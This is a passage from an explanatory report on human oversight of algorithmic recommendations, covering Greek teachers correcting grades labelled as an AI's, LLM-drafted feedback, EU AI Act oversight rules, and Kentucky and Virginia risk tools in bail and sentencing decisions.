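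How contact began may matter more for fairness. Students started, on average, fewer than one of these interactions in four years. Advisers, instructors, alerts and scheduled reviews prompted the rest, and about 95% of students met an adviser in person in their first year. Students who didn't know what to ask, or didn't like to ask, still got a meeting. At four of the other universities, many students never met their adviser, so a skilled adviser could help only those who came.

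Even in a meeting, an adviser can act only on what the student reveals. Suppose 20 of every 100 students in each of two groups have a problem an adviser could solve, but 80% of those students mention it in the first group and only 40% in the second. Equally skilled and well-meaning advisers would then help 16 of every 100 students in the first group and 8 in the second. The first group would gain twice as much even if the predictions were fair and advisers were justified every time they departed from them.

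Nobody has measured whether this happened at Georgia State, since the notes record only what students said. Black students' large gains are evidence against it, at least for race. At another American university, which serves mainly minority students, graduation gaps by race, sex and first-generation status persist despite an extensive advising system. *Racially Designed Discretion*, a 2026 conference paper, tries to explain why. Reserved students may also be at a disadvantage if advisers misread them. When Schechtman and colleagues sorted the notes, "low engagement" covered students who were standoffish in a meeting as well as those who didn't turn up.

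## Greece: teachers checking grades labelled as the work of an AI

In an experiment with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers, researchers showed each teacher a wrong mark for a pupil's work and attributed it to either a colleague or an AI. Teachers who thought an AI had given the mark corrected it less when it was too low, but the label made no clear difference when it was too high. The researchers had chosen the marks and knew the correct ones, whereas those at Georgia State knew what advisers had done but not which risk scores the advisers had seen.

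### A mark of five out of ten

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) describe an online survey that typically took about seven minutes. They invited teachers through official school email lists, regional school boards and professional forums. Each teacher marked one exercise from their own subject area, such as mathematics or Ancient Greek. The exercise came with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which of its five parts the pupil had got right.

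In the harsh version, four of the five parts were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one part was right, so the fair mark was 2. A computer randomly selected which version each teacher saw and whether the survey attributed the grade of 5 to a colleague or to an AI grading system.

The marks were labelled as an AI's, but no AI had produced them. The results therefore show how teachers respond to a mark they believe came from an AI, and do not measure the accuracy of any grading tool. The researchers had also asked ChatGPT-4o to grade the exercises, and found that its mistakes resembled the ones in their scenarios.

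Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the fair one, whichever direction the error took:

grading fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who raises the harsh 5 to a 7 has a gap of |7 − 8| = 1, while one who leaves it at 5 has a gap of 3. In the lenient version, a teacher who lowers the 5 to a 4 has a gap of |4 − 2| = 2.

### Harsh marks and generous marks

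| Suggested mark | Average gap, colleague | Average gap, AI | Estimated effect of the AI label | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Too high | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 | −0.63 to 0.41 |

For harsh marks, the gap was 1.38 points under the colleague label, and the AI label widened it by an estimated 0.30 points (22%). That estimate adjusts for teachers' subject, county and characteristics such as age and education. Adjusting only for subject and county gives 0.26 points, and the unadjusted difference is 0.20 points (14%). In a randomised experiment, such adjustments usually make an estimate more precise without changing it much. Here they changed it considerably, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

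An average of 0.30 points could come from many teachers changing their marks slightly or from a few keeping the mark they were shown. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or corrected it to 8, the label would have led 10 more teachers in every 100 to keep the 5.

The result for generous marks is too imprecise to show that the label didn't matter. Its interval includes an increase of 0.41 points, which is larger than the effect found for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between the two effects when they analyse both versions together. The difference seems less certain from the separate estimates, which are 0.41 points apart. If the estimates were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about 0.56 points.

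Teachers left larger errors when a mark was too generous than when it was too harsh, regardless of who was said to have given it. They may have been reluctant to take marks away from a pupil, or may have thought a 2 too severe for the work. Some commented that they take illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances into account. One asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if held back a year, a case in which the teacher's leniency would count as an error under the formula.

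No group of teachers marked the work without a suggested mark. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gap came from seeing a 5, or whether a wrong AI mark is worse than no AI mark.

The trial's public registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), is also less specific than the published analysis. It lists 600 planned participants in two groups, one for each label, and a plan to measure how close teachers' marks came to the first grader's mark. It doesn't mention harsh and lenient versions, although the main finding depends on separating them. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone treats that finding as settled.

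### Younger and more confident teachers

The AI label had its largest estimated effects on harsh marks among humanities teachers (0.53 points), teachers who rated their technological skills highly (0.49), those younger than 51 (0.46) and those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44). It had little detectable effect among science and mathematics teachers, those who rated their technological skills lower, older teachers and those with only a bachelor's degree. The effect did not clearly differ between men and women.

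Goulas and colleagues advise caution because the intervals for some of these groups overlap, including those for younger and older teachers. *AI blind spot*, an article from Monash Business School at Megalokonomou's university, is less cautious and describes the younger, better-educated and more confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark.

The estimates compare similar teachers under the two labels, so they don't show that younger teachers corrected the AI's marks less fully than older teachers did. Suppose younger teachers left an average gap of 1.0 when correcting a colleague and 1.5 when correcting an AI, while older teachers left 1.7 in both cases. The label would influence only the younger teachers, but they would still correct the AI's marks more fully than the older ones.

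Participants were also older than Greek schoolteachers overall, with an average age of about 50 compared with 40. About 8% had doctorates, compared with 2% nationally. If the effect depends on age and education, the average effect for all Greek teachers could be somewhat different.

### Low ratings for a grader that teachers followed

After marking the work, teachers rated the supposed grader from −5 to +5 on ability, good intentions, fairness, responsibility and how understandable its reasoning was. On average they rated the AI below the colleague, including on ability, yet they corrected its harsh marks less than the colleague's. Megalokonomou said in an interview that distrust had not made teachers more vigilant (Dolan 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*).

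Goulas and colleagues used mediation analysis to look for an explanation. This method splits the label's effect into a part that runs through a rating, called the indirect effect, and a remainder:

indirect effect = effect of the AI label on the rating × change in the gap for each extra point of the rating

The indirect effect through ability was 0.218 points, or 73% of the total effect of 0.300. The indirect effect through responsibility was 0.143 points, or 47%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap and the researchers analysed them one at a time. They interpret the result as a form of trust, in which teachers let a strict AI's marks stand because it seemed competent.

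That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the average ratings. If the AI label lowered perceived ability, the first term in the formula is negative, so the product can be positive only if the second term is also negative. That would mean that teachers who rated the grader's ability higher left smaller gaps. Goulas and colleagues instead say that the label raised perceived ability and that higher perceived ability widened the gap. Adjusting for teachers' characteristics could reverse the label's effect on the ratings, but this is unlikely because a computer assigned the labels at random.

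The AI's disadvantage in perceived ability was smaller when its mark was harsh than when it was generous. The researchers suggest that harshness made the AI look more competent. This may be true, but the difficulty remains, because the mediation analysis compares the AI with a colleague who gave the same harsh mark, and teachers still saw the AI as less able than that colleague.

Goulas and colleagues asked for the ratings after the marking so that the questions wouldn't influence the marks, but the marking could then have affected the ratings. A teacher who has just left a 5 in place may rate the grader more highly to justify the decision, and one who has just corrected it has a new reason to think the grader incompetent. Other factors, such as how carefully a teacher read the checklist, could also affect both the mark and the ratings. The researchers therefore call the analysis suggestive.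 They propose experiments that vary the evidence of a grader's reliability, for example by showing some teachers a good record of accuracy and others a poor one.

So the 73% is weak evidence that trust caused the deference. The experiment gives better evidence that stated distrust does not reliably predict behaviour. Goulas offers another explanation in the newspaper To Vima, that teachers tolerate mistakes from a system they consider objective. But teachers also rated the AI less fair than the colleague.

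It is unclear how much experience the teachers who gave these ratings had with AI. In the experiment's final questions, 48% said they used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons and 26% said they had never tried it. But in To Vima, Goulas put weekly use among Greek teachers at about 13% and said nearly half never used it.

### Checking without a checklist

The researchers deliberately used a checklist that made the fair mark easy to work out, so that they could study whether teachers would correct an error that was easy to see. In ordinary marking, a teacher must first notice the error, often late in a pile of essays and without an agreed answer. Goulas and colleagues say that this uncertainty could make teachers rely more on an AI or think more independently. Teachers who use a tool for months may also learn where it goes wrong, which they cannot do in a single exercise.

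Records from a platform in actual use suggest that many teachers change little of the feedback an AI drafts for them. In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) studied 117 teachers who used the Tutoria platform to mark short answers, mainly in Brazil. The teacher first tags an answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect. A language model then drafts a comment, which the teacher can accept, edit or rewrite.

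Teachers passed 78% of the 1,349 drafts on unchanged. About half of the teachers never edited a draft, while the most active tenth edited roughly two-thirds or more of theirs. Edited drafts were longer to begin with, and teachers tended to shorten them.

This compliance rate isn't evidence of automation bias, because Borchers and colleagues didn't judge whether the unchanged drafts were good. The teachers had also made the main judgment before the model wrote anything, by deciding whether the answer was correct. Some teachers who never changed a draft may have seen only a few. Still, the variation between teachers matters for pupils, because whether anyone corrects a bad comment depends on which teacher they have.

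### From harsh errors to a gap between groups

The experiment gave teachers no information about the pupil's sex, ethnicity or background, so it can't show whether they correct errors more readily for some groups than for others. But if the tool marks one group too harshly more often than another, it can produce a gap between them even when teachers treat every pupil alike.

Suppose every pupil in two groups deserves an 8. A tool wrongly gives a 5 to 30% of group A and 10% of group B, and marks everyone else correctly. Teachers then check the marks, but leave the wrong ones too low by the same average gap as in the experiment. That gap is 1.38 points if they think a colleague gave the mark, and 1.68 (1.38 + 0.30) if they think an AI did. Each group's average loss is the gap multiplied by the share of its pupils who wrongly got a 5.

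| Who checks the marks | Average loss, group A | Average loss, group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Teachers who think a colleague gave them | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Teachers who think an AI gave them | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.34 |

Even when grades are labelled as the work of an AI, teachers' checks nearly halve the difference between the groups. The label adds only 0.06 points to the difference that remains. Most of the rest comes from the tool's unequal errors and from teachers' habit of correcting only part of an error, whoever they think made it.

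Even when the average loss is small, some students can lose a lot. If a school requires a 7 for an advanced class, and teachers fail to correct half of the marks that are wrongly below 7, then 15% of group A and 5% of group B will miss a place they deserve. The school would not provide equality of opportunity, even though its teachers had reviewed every mark by the same standard.

If teachers follow a tool selectively, a gap could open between groups even if the tool made equal errors for each, but there is also some evidence that AI tools treat groups differently. FutureEd describes a Stanford study in which AI systems were told a pupil's background and varied their feedback on essays accordingly, shielding some groups from criticism. Too much praise could also hold a pupil back, though not through a lower mark. Other errors seem closer to random. Mühlhoff reports in *New Article* that the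 grading tools FelloFish and Edaira gave substantially different assessments of identical work. Random errors don't favour a group by themselves, but teachers could still correct them selectively.

Software that claims to detect AI-written text may lead more directly to harsh marks. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) asked 214 university teachers to assess the same Chinese course paper with an invented detection report. Teachers who saw a detection rate of 87% gave the paper lower marks than those who saw 7%. Highlighting some sentences in red made the reduction larger on several measures.

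Teachers gave the paper lower marks for clarity and logic as well as originality when it was labelled as the work of an AI. Suspecting that a machine wrote a paper is a reason to doubt its originality, but it shouldn't affect marks for clarity or logic. Du and colleagues cite earlier research in which some detectors wrongly flagged non-native writers of English more often than other writers. If teachers respond to such flags as they did in this experiment, those students would get lower marks for equally good work. The evidence is preliminary, since it comes from one paper and two extreme detection rates, and only 16 of the teachers had used such software before.

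### Trials of names, explanations and training

A follow-up trial could show whether teachers are selective about the AI guidance they follow. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) planned to give 3,000 teachers a pupil's handwritten work with randomly assigned names. A thousand would mark it alone, a thousand with an ordinary chatbot and a thousand with a specially trained assistant. Half of the trained assistants would give fair guidance and half systematically harsh guidance.

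The group marking alone would show how teachers mark without AI, which the first experiment did not measure. If teachers gave lower marks to some names, the researchers could see whether AI narrowed or widened that gap. They could also see whether teachers accepted harsh guidance more readily for some names. But only 500 teachers would get the harsh assistant, compared with 677 in the harsh half of the first experiment. Those 500 would be divided between names, so the trial could easily miss a moderate difference.

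The researchers expected to finish in July 2026. In August, Monash Business School still described work on AI and teachers' grading biases as a future project, and no results appear to have come out since.

The same is true of two related trials. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to give about 1,500 teachers either no suggested mark, an AI's mark, or an AI's mark with a short explanation. Some of the AI's marks would be wrong, so the trial would show whether explanations improve teachers' competence or only raise their trust.

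The other trial, planned in *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), tests training through an eight-week course for 1,200 Greek teachers. Half would start at once and half later. After five weeks of general training in AI, 300 of the first group would learn to check AI output for errors and bias, while the other 300 would learn about digital tools that don't use AI. All would mark exercises with AI recommendations of varying strictness. Comparing the two groups of 300 would isolate the value of training in oversight. The course was due to end in June 2026, but in August Monash Business School reported that the researchers were still developing a training programme on oversight.

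Earlier training studies had different aims. Nazaretsky, Ariely and colleagues (2022), in *Teachers' trust in AI-powered educational technology and a professional development program*, presented a course intended to increase teachers' trust in AI tools. They also recommended letting teachers change or override an AI's recommendations before pupils see them. Niewint-Gori, Storai and Mori (2026), in *Fostering AI literacy in education*, studied training for 60 secondary-school teachers in Italy and measured their knowledge of AI and their feelings about it.

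Neither outcome shows whether a teacher will correct a wrong mark. More trust could worsen the problem in the Greek experiment, if trust does lead teachers to let harsh marks stand. Less trust might not help either, since the Greek teachers already rated the AI poorly. Training would have to make teachers better at telling right marks from wrong ones, and no published study has yet tested whether it does this for marks suggested by an AI.

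### What European law will require of schools

Greece is in the European Union, where the AI Act will soon regulate many grading systems. According to the e-Assessment Association's *EU AI Act*, the Act classes the use of AI to evaluate what students have learned as high-risk. Having a teacher check each mark doesn't change that classification. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat human involvement as a condition for complying with the rules, but it doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk.

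Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the Act's rules, which include some exceptions. The Act's recitals give the example of software that checks a teacher's completed marks for departures from their usual pattern. The teacher marks first, so the software can't influence the first mark. The Greek experiment tested only the reverse order, in which teachers checked grades labelled as the work of an AI.

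Under Article 14 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, the school or other organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Greek teachers had the authority to change the mark and a checklist that showed them the right one, but on average they corrected only about half of the error. Meeting the Act's requirements on design and authority may therefore not be enough. Neither article requires a school to measure how often its teachers catch mistakes. A school could do so by including some marks it knows are wrong among those the teachers check, and comparing the corrections for different groups of pupils.

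A separate duty, which covers AI systems generally, concerns AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Organisations originally had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI literate. The European Commission proposed removing this duty, but legislators softened it instead, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Organisations must now take measures to help their staff develop AI literacy. They don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026). The stricter requirement of competence for people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

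The literacy duty already applies. The high-risk rules for education were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, because technical standards were late and some countries had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new date holds whether or not the standards are ready.

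Systems in use before that date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A private school could therefore keep using an older grading tool without taking on the new oversight duties. The exemption is narrower for systems intended for public authorities, which probably include many tools used in state schools. The original Act required those systems to comply by August 2030.

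## Kentucky: bail recommendations for Black and white defendants

In June 2011 a new Kentucky law recommended that judges release defendants without cash bail if a statistical tool rated their risk as low or moderate. Judges then did so more often, but Black defendants gained less than white defendants with the same scores. The main reason was that judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. Judges already had access to the predictions before the law, so the effect of the recommendation could be separated from the effect of the prediction itself.

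After an arrest, an American judge decides what the defendant must do to leave jail before trial. If the judge sets cash bail, a defendant who can't pay stays in jail without having been convicted of anything. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes how police in Fayette County arrested Keith White in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White couldn't pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

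### Twelve questions and a phone call

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976. From March 2011 to the middle of 2013, it used the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions used to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested before trial. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, far more than any other item. A history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2. Some questions were closer to measures of poverty. A defendant without a settled local address got 2 points, and one without a verified means of support got 1.

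A score of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. For example, a defendant with a pending case (7 points), a missed court date (2), an earlier misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scored 13 and was rated moderate risk. An earlier felony conviction would have added one point and made the rating high.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes how judges used the checklist. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a pretrial officer, who worked for the court, telephoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge decided within a few minutes. The officer could mention the risk level but not the number of points behind it.

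House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011, required judges to consider the defendant's risk level, which had previously been optional. The law recommended release without cash bail if the risk was low or moderate. Judges had to give a reason for overriding this recommendation, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

The new default was much more lenient than the judges had been. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without cash bail in only 32%. To match what judges were already doing, legislators would have had to recommend release for scores below 4 instead of below 14. The scores only ranked defendants by risk, so legislators had to decide how many to release, and they chose the higher cutoff because they wanted fewer people behind bars.

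### A rise that faded

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examined the law's effects using records of more than a million criminal cases. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. The increase was larger among low- and moderate-risk defendants. But by the beginning of 2016 more than half of the increase had disappeared, and Stevenson told the Intercept that judges were "going back to their prior ways". In Wake County, compliance rose after the superintendent insisted on it, but a legislature has no such authority over judges once it has passed a law.

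The law had less effect on how many people left jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but it rose by 4, from 63% to 67%. One reason is that many defendants pay their bail, so a judge who follows the recommendation saves them money but doesn't change whether they go home. Stevenson found that missed court dates and offences before trial increased.

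Judges overrode the recommendation in about two-thirds of cases, according to Stevenson's figures, cited in Molyneaux's *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* (2024). Albright's later estimates, which cover only the first two years and leave out some minor offences, imply a little more than half. The rate at which judges followed the recommendation overstates the law's influence, because about two-thirds of the decisions that followed it would probably have been the same without the law. Judges granted release without cash bail to 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants before the law and to roughly 46% afterwards.

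### Same risk level, different decisions

Albright's first study of the law, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), compared Black and white defendants with the same risk level. According to Molyneaux's summary, a gap in favour of white defendants was visible only after the law. Judges were more likely to override the recommendation for Black moderate-risk defendants than for white ones.

Under the formula from Ge and colleagues, a lenient default can easily create a gap where none existed. Suppose judges on their own would release 31% of eligible defendants in each group without cash bail, and the law recommends this for all of them. If judges follow the recommendation for a share p of a group, they release 31 + 69p percent of that group. Each 10-point difference in compliance between two groups then produces a gap of about 7 points in release rates. A more cautious recommendation would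 have limited the possible gap, but it would also have helped fewer people.

Defendants with the same risk level can have different scores, since "moderate" covers everyone from 6 points to 13. If Black defendants were more often near the top of that range, judges might have overridden the recommendation because of those defendants' records. In an earlier draft of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) therefore compared defendants with identical scores and found that Black defendants still benefited less.

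Even this comparison doesn't prove discrimination, because the officer also tells the judge about the alleged offence, which the checklist records little about. It could also understate any discrimination. A critic quoted by Government Technology argues that such tools are more likely to give Black defendants inflated scores. If that were true of Kentucky's checklist, Black defendants would be less risky than white defendants with the same score, and judges should have released them more often.

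### Differences within courts and between them

A statewide gap between Black and white defendants can arise because judges treat them differently, or because the courts that see more Black defendants follow the law less often for everyone. The table uses invented numbers to show that both causes can produce the same state totals. In this example, 80% of the state's Black defendants and 40% of its white defendants appear in a city court, and the rest appear in a rural one. The figures in the table are the percentages of defendants released without cash bail.

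| | City, Black | City, white | Rural, Black | Rural, white | State, Black | State, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| The rural court complies more | 35% | 35% | 55% | 55% | 39% | 47% |
| Both courts comply more for white defendants | 39% | 47% | 39% | 47% | 39% | 47% |

Let b and w be the shares of the state's Black and white defendants who appear in a given court, and B and W the rates at which that court releases them without cash bail. The statewide gap is then a sum over all courts:

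gap = Σ b × (W − B) + Σ (w − b) × W

The first sum is the part that arises within courts, and the second is the part between them. When only the rural court complies more, the first sum is zero and the second is (0.4 − 0.8) × 35 + (0.6 − 0.2) × 55, or 8 points. When both courts favour white defendants, all 8 points come from the first sum.

In Kentucky, most of the gap seems to come from differences between courts. Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention once she allowed for different trends in different regions. In a 2024 draft, Albright likewise attributes the racial difference in benefits primarily to differences across judges, since those who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. This leaves room for some unequal treatment by individual judges. The April 2025 version focuses on the recommendation's overall effect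 and no longer reports results by race in its main text.

Kentucky's counties differ enough for this to matter. According to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*, the share of cases in which defendants were released without monetary conditions ranged from 5% in McCracken County to 68% in Martin County. The consequences of an override also varied. Defendants paid in 99% of cases with cash bail in Hopkins County but in only 17% in Wolfe County, where setting bail usually meant keeping the defendant in jail.

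The remedy depends on which part of the gap is larger. Michael Thacker, of Kentucky's pretrial services, told Wired that his agency talks to judges about implicit bias in how they interpret scores (article reposted by Low, 2019). This might help with a judge who reads "moderate" differently for Black and white defendants, but not with one who ignores the recommendation for everyone in a court where many defendants are Black. To address that, the state would need to raise compliance in the courts where it is low, perhaps by publishing each court's override rate.

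A gap between courts may also reflect racial bias. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may feel that the law gives them less political protection if a release goes badly. If so, race influences how these judges respond to the law in all their cases, and white defendants in their courts lose out too. An auditor who compared only Black and white defendants before the same judge would miss this bias.

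### The same predictions with a new recommendation

Most places introduce a prediction and a recommendation together, so researchers can't tell which one changed people's decisions. Kentucky used the same checklist from 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013 and added the recommendation in June 2011. Albright used about 131,000 initial bail decisions from this period. The law that introduced the recommendation also required police to stop making arrests for many misdemeanours, so Albright left out those offences to keep the cases before and after the law comparable.

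Albright first compared the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got the new recommendation, with the change for high-risk defendants, who didn't:

effect = change for low and moderate risk − change for high risk

Release without cash bail rose by 15 percentage points more in the first group than in the second, which is about half of the first group's starting rate of 31%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the law, though there were fewer than three months of earlier data to check.

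The second comparison used regression discontinuity, which researchers also applied to Wake County's algebra cutoff and Wisconsin's red labels. After the law, defendants just below the 14-point cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without cash bail than those just above it. The recommendation doesn't explain the whole gap, because crossing the cutoff also changes the label from "moderate" to "high", and defendants above it are more likely to have a felony conviction. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of nearly 40% over the 16% rate for defendants with 14 points.

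The law also made judges consider the risk level, which some may have been hearing for the first time, so part of the 6.2 points could come from the prediction rather than the recommendation. Albright estimated how often judges had used the risk levels before the law by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The jump at that boundary was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

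For the other 20%, the law introduced the prediction and the recommendation at once. If L is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", then

effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.20 × L

L is at most about 8.1 points, because 80% of it can't exceed the 6.5-point jump before the law. The recommendation's own effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30% to 40%. (McKay's article gives 50%, from an earlier draft.) This range allows for the unknown size of L but not for chance, and the estimates from before the law are noisy. The range also assumes that judges who had not been using the risk levels would react to them as the others did.

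A simpler check, which avoids most of these difficulties, is to look at defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk points. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so the label added no new information. Yet their rate of release without cash bail also rose, by 14 to 15 percentage points from 66%.

### Who takes the blame

If a recommendation only conveyed information, it should have had no effect on judges who already knew the risk level. Albright's explanation is that it changed what a mistake would cost them. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. When a judge keeps someone in jail who would have behaved perfectly well, nobody ever finds out. In Albright's model, a judge sets cash bail when

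P(misconduct if released) × cost of a release that goes wrong > P(detention if bail is set) × cost of detaining someone

These are harms to the judge, mainly damage to reputation. Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct and a 50% chance of being unable to pay bail. If a bad release would bring the judge 4 units of blame and a detention 1 unit, the left side is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and the right side is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the judge sets bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. The judge can point to the law if something goes wrong, so the blame for a bad release falls to 2 units. The left side becomes 0.4 and the judge releases the defendant, although the predicted risk of misconduct is still 20%.

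Some evidence from elsewhere fits this account. Albright cites reports that judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Albright also cites a study by Hausman (2024), in which the US immigration authorities released half as many people after their risk tool stopped recommending release, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts and reports that they invoked scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, partly because of public scrutiny. Those judges also used scores as cover, but for strict decisions, whereas Kentucky's law offered cover only for lenient ones.

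But the Kentucky data don't show that blame was the reason. Judges may have followed the recommendation because it was the law, or because they took it as a sign of how much risk the public would accept. A few may have wanted to avoid the small effort of giving a reason. Any of these would produce the same jump at 14 points. The recommendation may also have carried more weight than advice on a screen would, because it came from a legislature.

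The blame account also doesn't explain why the early gains faded. Perhaps the law gave judges less protection as people forgot about it, or a few releases went badly and judges took the blame anyway. Albright's data end in mid-2013, when Kentucky replaced the checklist with another tool, so they don't cover the later years that Stevenson studied.

### Experiments with lay people

Court records show what judges decided but not how a score changed their view of a defendant. Green and Chen studied this effect in *Disparate Interactions* (2019) with members of the public recruited online. Participants read short profiles of defendants, which included their race, and estimated how likely each was to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Some also saw a risk tool's prediction. Comparing the two groups' estimates showed that the tool led participants to make higher estimates for Black defendants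 and lower ones for white defendants.

This can happen even if the tool and the participants both start out even-handed. In a hypothetical case, people judging alone put the risk at 30% for both a Black defendant and a white one, and the tool puts both at 50%. With the tool's help, people raise their estimate to 45% for the Black defendant but only to 40% for the white one. The 5-point gap arises entirely because they move further toward the tool's higher estimate when the defendant is Black.

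In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen asked 2,140 lay participants to make decisions as well as predictions. In the bail version, seeing the tool's predictions made people more sensitive to increases in risk when they decided whom to release, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. If one group has higher perceived risk on average, giving risk more weight is enough to widen the gap, even when people read scores the same way regardless of race.

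These effects probably aren't the same size among judges. Judges have legal training and long experience, and they have to answer for their decisions, whereas the participants' choices didn't send anyone to jail. The participants also received predictions without a recommendation from the legislature, so the experiments can't test whether the political cover from such a recommendation affects decisions.

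The general pattern is more likely to carry over, because an experiment with real judges found something similar. The Wired article explains that 340 judges sentenced defendants in made-up drug cases, with or without a risk score. According to Molyneaux, judges who didn't see the score were less likely to incarcerate poor defendants than affluent ones, and seeing the score reversed this. Although the cases were hypothetical and the experiment concerned wealth and sentencing rather than race and bail, the result is a reason to doubt that professional experience prevents people from interpreting a score through what they already believe about a defendant.

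In Kentucky, such a tendency could explain only the part of the gap that arose within courts. It can't explain why some judges followed the recommendation less often for Black and white defendants alike, unless the race of the people who usually came before them influenced how they saw the whole law. Albright told Wired that training people to use predictions deserves as much effort as the predictions themselves. Training for the Kentucky judges would also have to address why they rejected recommendations they understood.

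### Release without a judge

In 2017, Molyneaux writes, Kentucky began using its risk tool to release low-risk defendants without involving a judge, so judges could no longer selectively override the tool's recommendations in these cases. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences. The programme reduced the total hours they spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points.

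When low-risk defendants are released automatically, judges still decide the moderate-risk cases. Albright's first study found that in those cases judges were more likely to override the recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants.

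## Virginia: sentencing judges and advice that is followed only in part

Kentucky's recommendations were for defendants awaiting trial. In July 2002 Virginia began giving judges similar recommendations for sentencing. A checklist identified people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who were at low risk of reoffending, and recommended a lighter punishment for them. Judges followed the recommendation in fewer than half of cases, and neither imprisonment nor reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool tended to rate as high risk. Researchers later used Virginia's records to test a way of designing recommendations that can't widen a gap between groups, however selectively people follow them.

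### A box on the cover sheet

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free prison beds for them, legislators asked a new body, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, to find the quarter of nonviolent offenders who posed the least risk, so that judges could divert them from prison. According to *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020), Virginia was the first state to make risk assessment a formal part of sentencing.

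The commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to see which recorded facts predicted a new felony conviction within three years of release. Its checklist gave points for the type of offence, earlier convictions and imprisonment, recent arrests, age, sex, employment and marital status. Being under 30 added 13 points, while having served five or more earlier terms in prison or jail added 9. A 2013 revision removed employment and marital status.

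A probation officer or prosecutor filled in the checklist for defendants who had no violent conviction and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommended prison or jail. If the score was below a cutoff, the officer ticked the "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" box on the cover sheet. The alternative was probation or a shorter term in a local jail for defendants facing more than a year in prison, and probation or another sentence without confinement for those facing jail.

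Judges could ignore the box without giving a reason. They must justify departures from the guidelines in writing, and since 2009 legislators have formally considered compliance with the guidelines when deciding whether to reappoint a judge. But the box only widened the range of sentences that the guidelines allowed, so judges complied whether they diverted a low-risk defendant or imposed the usual prison term.

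The records also reflect prosecutors' choices. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions come from guilty pleas, often with a sentence that the prosecutor negotiated and the judge only has to approve.

### Fewer than half of the recommendations

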